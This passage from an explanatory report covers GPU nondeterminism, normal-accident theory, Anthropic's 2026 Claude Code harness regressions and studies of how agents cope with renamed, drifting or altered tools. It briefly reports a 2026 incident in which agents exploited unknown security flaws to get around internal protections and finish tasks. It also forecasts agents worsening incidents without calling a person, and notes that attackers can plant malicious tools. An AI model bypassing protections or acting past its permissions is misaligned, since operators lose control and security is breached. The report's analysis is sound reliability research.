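The effect on scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bf16, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with zero in fp32. But AIME has only 30 questions, and on a 500-question test the standard deviation was about 1 point.

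Engineers quickly adopted the lab's remedy, although it slows servers down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support within two weeks, and vLLM's *batch invariance* describes an option that developers have to switch on. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that the remedy slows requests for everyone who shares a server. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed reproducible output, the server's total speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

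Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in batches of a fixed shape and redoes any that differ. More than half of requests needed no correction. *MarginGate* (2026) saves more work by rechecking only near-ties, which were 18.56 per cent of steps for one model but 49.50 per cent for another. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the batch size constant during token generation by adding dummy entries. They report 15 to 324 per cent more output per second than with the lab's approach.

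Most of these methods guarantee identical results on only one kind of hardware. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. Those layers then gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Their result doesn't extend to Trainium or TPUs, which Anthropic also uses.

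Cooper and colleagues also found variation that came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system message, so the prompts changed when tests ran past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs. Fixing the date removed the effect.

Reproducible output would have made the lost-token fault easier to find, because engineers could have replayed a failed request and traced the first wrong token. It would not have prevented the fault, since a sampler can produce the same error every time.

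### Latent faults and normal accidents

The top-k fault did no visible harm until another change exposed it. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, argues that complex systems always contain such latent faults, and that nobody can fully eliminate them because it is hard to see in advance how they might contribute to an accident. He adds that redundancy and human effort keep these systems working anyway. He also warns that changes meant to remove familiar failures can introduce rarer and worse ones. The sampling rewrite closely fits this warning, because it corrected a known precision problem and exposed an unknown compiler fault.

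The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a related theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a "normal accident", small failures interact in ways designers did not foresee and defeat the safeguards. Such accidents are "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. *Accidents, Normal* explains that four failures combined at Three Mile Island, including one in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one alone.

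The first of the two conditions in Perrow's theory is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in unexpected ways. According to extracts from Perrow's book in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), people usually cannot understand these interactions for some critical period. This matches the weeks of contradictory reports about Claude and the workaround for one fault that concealed another.

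The second condition is tight coupling, which means that processes cannot wait, operators have few substitutes for a failed part, and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Claude's servers fit this description poorly, because engineers could restore the previous software, other servers could take over, and users could ask again. In Perrow's scheme, the service is more like a university than a nuclear plant. A university is also complex, but a substitute can fill in for an absent teacher.

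Cook's claim that it is fundamentally wrong to attribute an accident to a single root cause also fits these faults less well. The lost tokens had several causes, including the compiler fault, the use of an approximation and the removal of the workaround. But the corrupted output seems to have needed only one wrong setting, and reversing it ended the problem. Cook might answer that his claim concerns catastrophes, which these faults were not.

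Cook also expects repairs to make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, which fairly describes the December workaround. The final repair did the opposite, replacing an approximate operation with an exact one and reducing the mix of numerical formats. This is consistent with Perrow's theory, in which most systems become simpler and less tightly coupled over time.

A single case cannot show how often latent faults cause trouble. Perrow criticises investigators who find two conditions present after an accident and blame them without checking plants where the same conditions did no harm. Engineers often remove old workarounds, and nobody writes a postmortem when nothing goes wrong.

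### When agents make the repairs

Anthropic's engineers took weeks to separate the three faults. Some engineers now want AI agents to respond first to such incidents and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases. In a complex incident, however, the agents might make changes that worsen the problem instead of calling a person. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making them.

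Hochstein argues that software that can handle many kinds of failure has to be complex itself, which makes its behaviour harder to predict when it meets a failure it cannot handle. Hochstein points to a 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal protections and complete their tasks. That incident shows that agents can act in ways their developers did not expect, but it did not begin with an attempt to repair a failing service, so Hochstein's scenario remains a forecast.

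The risk also depends on what the agents are allowed to change. In 2025, restoring earlier software ended the corrupted output and the lost tokens before the engineers fully understood the compiler fault. An agent that could only undo recent releases could have done far less harm than one that could rewrite the sampler, though it would still have had to work out which of several recent changes to undo.

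## Claude Code's harness changes of March and April 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, especially at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code's harness; the models and the serving software were working normally this time. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API through which other companies use the models directly.

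| Change | Active | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster and cheaper return to old sessions |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter output |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its engineers could not tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The problems did not appear in their own use of Claude Code or in their evaluations.

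### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request. Higher effort generally gives better answers, but the model reasons for longer and the user reaches the usage limit sooner. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then waited so long that the program appeared to have frozen.

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. The company made it the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users.

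Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector, but most people kept the default. One user replied to Cherny that they had not known about the change until the output got much worse, and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

No software malfunctioned here. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of quality, and the company misjudged how much users would mind it.

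### Reasoning that disappeared on every turn

The second change was meant to save money on old conversations. Claude Code sends the entire conversation with every request. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the API reuses cached calculations only up to the first difference from the previous request.

The stored calculations expire after a session has been idle for some time, in this case an hour. In another Hacker News discussion, Cherny gave the extreme example of a user who returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens. The API has to process all of it again, which uses up a large part of the user's allowance. Anthropic first tried advising users and showing a tip to start afresh. It then tested removing old tool results, messages or reasoning from such conversations, and removing the reasoning worked best.

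Anthropic planned to remove old reasoning only once, on the first request after the break, when the cache was empty anyway. The harness would then go back to sending the reasoning. To remove it, the harness used an API option described in Anthropic's *Context editing*. The harness keeps the full history on the user's computer, and the API removes old reasoning from any request that includes the option. With the value Anthropic chose, the API keeps only the reasoning from the current turn, which continues through tool results and ends when the user sends a new message.

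A coding error made the harness include this option in every request after the break until the user closed the program. Suppose a user asks the agent to correct a rounding error in a shop's prices. The agent investigates, and the user leaves for two hours.

1. The user returns and types "Go on." The API removes the old reasoning, as planned. The agent reads the code again and reasons that it must not touch the shared rounding function, because the payroll program relies on it. It corrects the shopping basket instead.
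2. The user types "Now fix the invoices." This request should include the reasoning about payroll, but the API removes it. The agent can still see that it edited the basket, but no longer why it left the shared function alone. It may now edit that function.
3. While the agent is running tests, the user adds "Update the change log too." This message starts a new turn, so the API also removes the reasoning behind the unfinished work on the invoices.

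The agent carried on because each request was still a valid conversation. It contained the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, which were enough for the model to produce a plausible next step, and nothing in it showed that the agent's earlier reasons were missing. In other cases, an agent loses an instruction when its harness shortens the context. Here the agent still had its instructions but had lost its reasons for carrying them out in a particular way. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

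The fault also defeated the purpose of the change. Removing the last turn's reasoning altered the conversation at that point, so the API could not reuse its cached calculations for anything after it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an audit of Claude Code by the user benvanik, lists the price of reading a token from the cache as a tenth of the normal rate and the price of writing one as 1.25 times that rate. Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, and 60,000 of them come after the removed reasoning. A normal request would read all of them from the cache, which would cost as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. The faulty request would read 40,000 and write 60,000, which would cost as much as 4,000 + 75,000 = 79,000 ordinary tokens, or nearly eight times as much. Anthropic believes that such cache misses explain why some users reached their usage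 limits unexpectedly fast.

Users in the Hacker News discussion also criticized the intended version. Several wanted to choose whether to pay for the full history, and one complained that Anthropic had removed reasoning from saved sessions without announcing it.

### How the fault passed every check

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The error was in the interaction between the harness's management of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning, which fits the prediction that faults cluster between layers. The error also appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour and then continued for at least two turns. A test that ended with the first request after the break would have passed, because the API was supposed to remove reasoning at that point.

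Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One was a change to message queuing on Anthropic's servers that applied only to staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. In 2025, a workaround in the sampler had similarly concealed a compiler fault.

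These sessions are routine for some people, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison had 11 sessions open that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. As in the theory's managed forest, the protection was thinnest where the designers expected little trouble, and they seem to have underestimated how often trouble would arise there.

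A more specific test might have caught the bug. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each API response lists how many turns of reasoning the API has removed. A test could resume an old session, send two messages and check that the second response lists no removals. The engineers could also have watched cache use. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, published a week after the postmortem, says the company has alerts for low cache use and treats serious drops as incidents. The postmortem mentions no such alert. Perhaps the affected sessions were too small a share of traffic to trigger one.

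### A length limit with a side effect

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it with the model on 16 April.

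While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

Anthropic does not explain in the postmortem why the limit did harm, except to note that it acted in combination with other prompt changes. The reason may be that the text between tool calls also serves as working notes. The model rereads this text at every later step, so limiting what users see also limits what the model can use. The case for removing the limit was reasonable but not overwhelming. Anthropic does not report how many tasks the evaluation contained, and a drop of that size can easily occur by chance on a few hundred tasks, although chance is less likely because the drop appeared in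 two models.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also describes a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the announced removal. The user wrote a program to counteract them and reported better output. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because it rests on one person's impression of their own fix.

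### Different mistakes and their remedies

Better tests would have helped with only two of the changes, because Anthropic already knew that lower effort reduced quality. The remedies it announced are more varied:

| Change | What went wrong | Announced remedies that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | A deliberate trade-off that users disliked | Gradual release and a waiting period for changes that might reduce intelligence; fuller explanations of product decisions |
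| Cleared reasoning | A coding error | More staff on the exact public version; a better automated code reviewer that can see related code |
| Length limit | A side effect that the tests did not cover | Broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt; continued ablations; tools for reviewing prompt changes; limiting model-specific changes to the model concerned |

Part of the damage was avoidable, and the last of these remedies addresses it. Anthropic wrote the length limit to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

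Anthropic tested the improved code review on the change that had introduced the clearing fault. Opus 4.7 found the fault when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine, and they did not report how often the reviewer would flag sound code.

Moving staff to the public version would have removed the staff-only experiment, but it might not have exposed the clearing fault, because the display change also hid that fault in public versions. Broad evaluations could also miss the fault if every task starts in a fresh session. Anthropic says it was able to make the repairs because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples.

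Later versions of Claude Code show users how often the cache fails and, where possible, the likely cause. They may also summarise a long conversation that has been idle, and users can turn this off.

### What one user's logs showed

Before Anthropic's postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published evidence of a decline. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences. Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub and Ben Vanik supplied the data analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). According to Vanik's published version, Claude wrote the report from Vanik's logs. The logs covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April.

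The report's main finding is that Claude increasingly edited code without first reading it:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's postmortem supports the general complaint. Claude Code got worse in March, less reasoning tends to reduce quality, and the unexpected use of allowances was real. InfoQ concludes that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates only partly match. Most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first change. The logs overlap with the clearing fault by only a week and end before the length limit began.

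Laurenzo and Vanik blamed a feature that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic introduced gradually in early March. Cherny replied that the feature changed only the display, and that analysing logs without visible reasoning could give misleading results. His objection does not refute the February figures. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, whose length correlated at 0.97 with the length of the reasoning when both were visible. From the signatures, the report estimated that the typical block had shrunk by 67 per cent by late February, before the feature hid any reasoning.

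Cherny offered another explanation for the problems in February. Opus 4.6 had launched on February 9 with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason on each turn. After reading five transcripts from a different user, Cherny reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, even though the effort setting was high. Anthropic was still investigating at that point. Adaptive thinking may therefore be another cause, but the postmortem does not list it.

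Vanik's work also changed during these months, which makes the comparison less reliable. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than five or ten in March, on more projects. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the early period and about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. The most quoted figure is that a program Vanik wrote to stop Claude from giving up early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This figure is especially weak because Vanik wrote the program in response to that behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier.

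The report's suggestion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times has little support. Its hourly figures are erratic, and after 8 March they show more reasoning during working hours than outside them. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that many users shared the suspicion, partly because Anthropic's early replies had implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes.

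### How typical the case is

OpenAI had done a similar investigation six months earlier, after complaints about its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes and no single large one. The causes included some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a fault in constrained decoding that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The decoding fault affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

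Shortening the conversation harmed Codex, as it had Claude Code. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that Codex performed worse the more times it summarised a conversation within a session. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers, and Anthropic later promised to do this for more of its own staff. OpenAI also found that its software had been adding two extra line breaks around the list of tools, but concluded that they made no difference. It found no harm from two months of changes to the prompt.

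Companies choose which investigations to publish, so a controlled study is a better guide to how often harness changes cause problems. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on 50 software repair tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without significantly improving the success rate. Changes to two components, the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages the conversation, were most often associated with worse results, and Anthropic's clearing fault involved both.

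Every specific regression that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the project's automated checks. They suggest that cost keeps developers from running full benchmarks on each change. Their own test was fairly small, though. If an agent solves 60 per cent of 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the study could not have reliably detected a 3 per cent drop in a single release.

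Such faults continued after Anthropic's postmortem. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July release of Codex that reversed a change to the prompt for its automatic reviewer. That change had also passed all the automated checks before it made the agent worse.

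## Experiments that change the tools

When Claude Code got worse in 2026, three changes overlapped, and engineers had to work out which had caused which complaint. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same model the same task and changing only its tools. They can rename a tool, add a similar one, rewrite a description or alter a result. If such small changes did great damage, that would support the prediction about small breaches of a protocol.

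### New names for the same tools

Developers often train agents on recordings of a stronger model at work, a method called trajectory fine-tuning. An agent trained this way may learn what each tool does, or it may only memorise which words to produce in which situation. Both give the same test score as long as the tools keep their names.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated the two by renaming the tools in 16 test environments. In one version they used synonyms, and in another they used meaningless strings. The prompt still described what every tool did, and a small program translated the agent's calls back into the original names, so the tasks themselves stayed the same. This is their list for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores:

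| Original name | Synonym | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|
| go to | navigate to | z1 |
| take | grab | z2 |
| put | place | z3 |
| open | unseal | z4 |
| close | seal | z5 |
| toggle | switch | z6 |
| heat | warm | z7 |
| cool | chill | z8 |
| clean | wash | z9 |
| inventory | bag | z10 |
| look | observe | z11 |
| examine | inspect | z12 |
| use | employ | z13 |

An agent that reads the descriptions can work with any of these columns, but one that has memorised the words will keep producing "go to", which the environment now rejects. One trained agent kept using "go to" even after the environment had told it to use "navigate to". In a simulated science laboratory, a small Gemma 3 model made 13 calls per task with outdated names after training, compared with 0.15 before.

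The largest losses came in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The AgentLM models in this table are versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on recordings, including some from this shop. The figures are average rewards out of 100:

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
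| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Changing two words, "search" and "click", cut the AgentLM models' reward by more than 90 per cent. But memorised recordings cannot be the only cause of such failures, because GPT-5-mini's performance also collapsed when the names had no meaning.

Gu and colleagues also trained several models themselves, with milder results. In the science laboratory, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.1 to 86.2 with the original names. With synonyms, the trained model scored 67.1 and the untrained model 55.3, so part of what it had learned did not depend on the names. In ALFWorld, training raised the success rate from 46 to 51 per cent with the original names but lowered it from 47 to 36.5 per cent with synonyms.

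A second test offered the agent both names for every tool at once. If the agent used the original names o_k times and the synonyms s_k times in task k, its reliance on the original interface over K tasks is

```
exp( (1/K) Σ_k log( (o_k + 1) / (s_k + 1) ) )
```

A value of 1 means no preference. AgentLM-70B scored 9.9 on household chores but 0.93 in the shop, where renaming had eliminated nearly all its reward. The two tests therefore measure different things. Perhaps the agent could work normally as long as the familiar names appeared somewhere in the prompt.

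Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many tools from few recordings. This explanation fits the science laboratory, which has 26 actions, better than the shop, which has two. Qwen3-8B, which learned from different recordings, lost at most 6 points in a version of the same shop, so trajectory fine-tuning does not always produce the collapse.

### Changes that tools undergo after deployment

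Suppliers revise tool descriptions, rename arguments and add new tools, but they rarely replace a tool's name with "z1". Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) imitated the first three kinds of change in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They checked how realistic their imitations were against 11 entries in the public changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched directly, three were similar, and two described larger redesigns.

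They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks in which it had to work out the right tool call from a conversation between several people:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The four starting scores come from separate runs of the same test and differ by up to a point, so the losses in the first two rows could be due to chance. Adding a tool caused most of the drop in scores. But each task had originally offered only one tool, so the model had not had to choose between tools before. Adding one tool to a list of 50 might lower scores less.

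In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) obtained a different ranking. They altered four kinds of input: the user's request, written procedures, earlier conversation context and tool definitions. In each, they removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors, which gives 12 combinations. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents) and 25 that use office and other software (Toolathlon), once with unaltered inputs and once with each combination.

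Every model did worse on both sets. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 per cent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4 per cent. Among the five models with detailed results, altered procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents and missing information in the user's request did the most on Toolathlon, while changes to tools did less. When information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking the user for it.

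Xu and colleagues compared several ways of changing the tools for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 percentage points. In one case, the new description wrongly restricted a file reader to certain file types. Removing a tool lowered success by 5.3 points, and adding a nonexistent one lowered it by 4.3. The comparison rests on very few tasks. The three drops are net losses of four tasks out of 19, one out of 19 and one out of 23, respectively.

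The two studies are easier to reconcile if the results depend on whether the tool's description remains true. The outdated examples in the drift study contained old arguments but still described the right tool. A false description misleads the agent about what the tool does. Because the tool still accepts every call, the agent gets no error message to reveal the problem, as it would if it called a nonexistent tool.

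Agents seldom noticed such problems by themselves. Xu and colleagues read 30 records in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the normal task but failed the altered one. In 27, the model never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. In 13, it accepted a corrupted value and carried it into later steps. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often the model noticed an error and recovered.

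### Altered results and combined changes

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) changed the tool names and descriptions that a model sees before it makes a call, as well as what the tools returned afterwards. It ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on many versions of 48 basic tasks with 16 simulated tools, which produced 15,456 cases.

| What changed | Average success |
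|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Running the tool (timeouts and similar failures) | 68.8% |
| The tool's result | 45.5% |

All seven models did worst on altered results, though some of their failures were on tasks that nobody could have solved. In the hardest kind of case, the researchers removed evidence from the result, and models succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time. A human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 mild cases but in only 7 of 20 severe ones. The models did fall short on the mild cases that the reviewer found recoverable, where at least one of the seven succeeded on only 23 of 48. Leaving out all the cases with removed evidence raises the average for altered results to about 56 per cent, which is still the lowest in the table.

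Altered tool results may do so much damage because they can still match the format that a protocol such as MCP requires. An attacker's text can match it too.

Zheng and colleagues then combined changes from two categories. They tested five pairs at two strengths and compared the result with the more harmful change of each pair alone:

| Strength | More harmful change alone | Average of the two alone | Both together |
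|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62.1% | 75.4% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 50.7% | 20.0% |

They conclude that tests of single changes cannot predict the effect of a combination, but the averages support a weaker conclusion. Even two unrelated changes do more harm together than either does alone. If their failures are independent, the probability of surviving both is the product of the two success rates. At medium strength, the averages imply success rates of 62.1 and 88.7 per cent for the two changes alone, so independence predicts about 55 per cent for the combination, but the actual rate was only 44.8 per cent. At heavy strength, the same calculation predicts 21 per cent, which almost exactly matches the actual rate. Multiplying averages is a rough method, but it suggests that the changes reinforced each other only at medium strength.

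Individual pairs of changes varied more. Relative to the single changes, the models did worst when similar tools had blurred descriptions and the result contained competing answers, which made both the choice of tool and the result uncertain. Two combinations did less harm than their more harmful change did alone, by 11.4 and 7.7 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to extra signs of trouble that made the failure easier to classify, or to success rates that were already near the minimum. Someone who tests only single changes could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm from a particular pair.

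### Training on varied interfaces

The theory of layered architectures predicts that protecting against one disturbance often creates sensitivity to another, so each remedy for these failures also tests the theory. The simplest remedy for unfamiliar names is to translate them. When Zheng and colleagues listed familiar names beside the altered ones, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on all 30 tasks, up from 21.

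Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, built a translator that gives every tool a neutral name, such as `function_01`, and converts the model's calls back. They first confirmed the collapse in the simulated shop, where AgentLM-7B's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". With the translator and no further training, the reward recovered to 75.7.

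They also developed a training method that presents each task with two versions of the tool list. One version uses neutral names. The other uses different neutral names in a different order, and adds an inferior twin of every tool, for example one whose description marks it as deprecated. Ordinary training on varied interfaces rewards correct calls under each version separately. The new method also penalises the model for choosing differently under the two versions. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

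```
D = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )
```

where q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a from the first list and p(a) is the probability of choosing its equivalent from the altered list. Suppose the model chooses the forecast tool with probability 0.9 and a map tool with probability 0.1, but the altered list changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. If the probabilities stay the same, D is zero.

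Tajdini and colleagues tested whether training on some changes helps with others by giving the models 2,501 questions with 13 kinds of change that had been left out of training. The changes included typing errors, corrupted duplicates of tools, and a cheaper or faster equivalent under a new name.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, normal | Qwen2.5-3B, new changes | Qwen3.5-4B, normal | Qwen3.5-4B, new changes |
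|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.7% | 33.9% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| One interface | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Varied interfaces | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied interfaces with the penalty | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Varied training therefore helped with changes that the models had not seen in training, and the penalty added another one or two points. Some of the older model's gain came from the translator, which the last two rows use. When the models were trained on one interface, adding the translator raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the new changes from 40.6 to 49.5 per cent but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 76.4 to 73.4. The scoring is also debatable for a third of the test, where the user expressed no preference about cost or speed but a call to the more expensive or slower tool still counted as an error.

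A narrower kind of training did harm. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with different sets of changes, in each case with the penalty except in the first row below. They then asked it to use the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools, and varied which one came first in the list:

| Changes during training | Normal questions | Right tool first | Wrong tool first | Average of the two orders |
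|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 59.7% | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| One near-duplicate tool added | 74.7% | 70.8% | 16.5% | 43.7% |
| Tools in a different order | 73.5% | 36.3% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Inferior twins and a different order | 74.7% | 60.5% | 46.9% | 53.7% |

After training with one added tool, changing only the order of the tool list moved accuracy from 70.8 to 16.5 per cent. The model had apparently learned to choose by position instead of reading the stated costs. A developer who looked only at normal questions would have seen a four-point improvement. Changing the order during training reversed the bias, and only combining twins with reordering reduced it to about 14 points.

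The second row closely matches the theory's prediction, since practice with one disturbance made the model more fragile to another. The last row is harder for the theory to explain, because broader training reduced that fragility without any loss on normal questions. A new weakness may have appeared in simulated customer-service conversations. In those for a shop, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 after training with the penalty and 66.7 after training on one interface. In those for an airline, it scored 68.0 and 76.0. These differences are uncertain because the individual scores have margins of error of up to 14 points and the researchers trained each model only once.

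The penalty also led Qwen3.5-4B to call no tool in 388 more of 30,012 cases. A model that never calls a tool behaves consistently under every interface, so the penalty partly rewards inaction. Training also did not help AgentLM-7B handle misleading names. When the researchers swapped the names "search" and "click" in the shop, the model scored zero both before and after training, so it still needed the translator.

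### Strict schemas and repairs

Harness developers can also try to prevent or repair bad tool calls without changing the model. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave an agent the same tools in three ways: with a prose description, with a strict schema, and with a schema plus detailed error messages. The agent had to diagnose software faults within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

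The agent used a model with half a billion parameters, and it solved none of the eight tasks under any condition. Schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Valid calls that failed when the tool ran fell from 0.54 to zero. In total, wasted calls hardly changed, from 6.86 to 6.75 per run. The step limits averaged seven, so the agent wasted nearly every step. Adding detailed error messages changed none of these averages, but the model was too weak to show whether better messages would help a capable agent.

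Error messages did help the larger model in the study of interface drift. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checks each call for a valid tool name, required arguments and correct structure. If a call fails this check, the harness sends the model the call, a list of its errors and a short description of the tool, and asks for one correction. If the model has not named a tool, the harness first asks it to choose one from the list of tools.

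| Response to an invalid call | Conversation tasks | Function-calling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Repeat the same request | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Report an error and list the tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Report the specific errors and request a repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The specific feedback accounts for most of the improvement, because a second attempt without it gained at most two points. The repairs broke no answers that had been correct before the tools changed. They also fixed some mistakes that Qwen3.5-9B made with the original tools, so not all of the gain is recovery from drift. In the main runs, the repairs increased token use by about a third on the conversation tasks and by almost half on the others.

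The checker detects only invalid calls. Of the 85 wrong answers on the conversation tasks after the change, 22 were valid calls that passed the check. The method also works only if the model names a tool. Llama 4 Scout often did not, and the repairs recovered only 1 of the 11 answers it had lost. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that if an attacker adds a malicious tool to the list, the repair layer may turn a failed call to that tool into a successful one, so developers should also check where new tools come from. A layer that protects against accidents would then help an attacker, as the theory predicts for added protections.

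### Recovery from failed tools

Tools can time out or return wrong data even when an agent calls them correctly. The right response depends on whether the fault will pass. If a test injects faults at random, an agent that always retries will look skilful whenever the fault disappears. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes each scenario in advance. In one, retrying the same tool can work. In another, a tool stays blocked and the agent must switch to an equivalent one. In a third, every route stays blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

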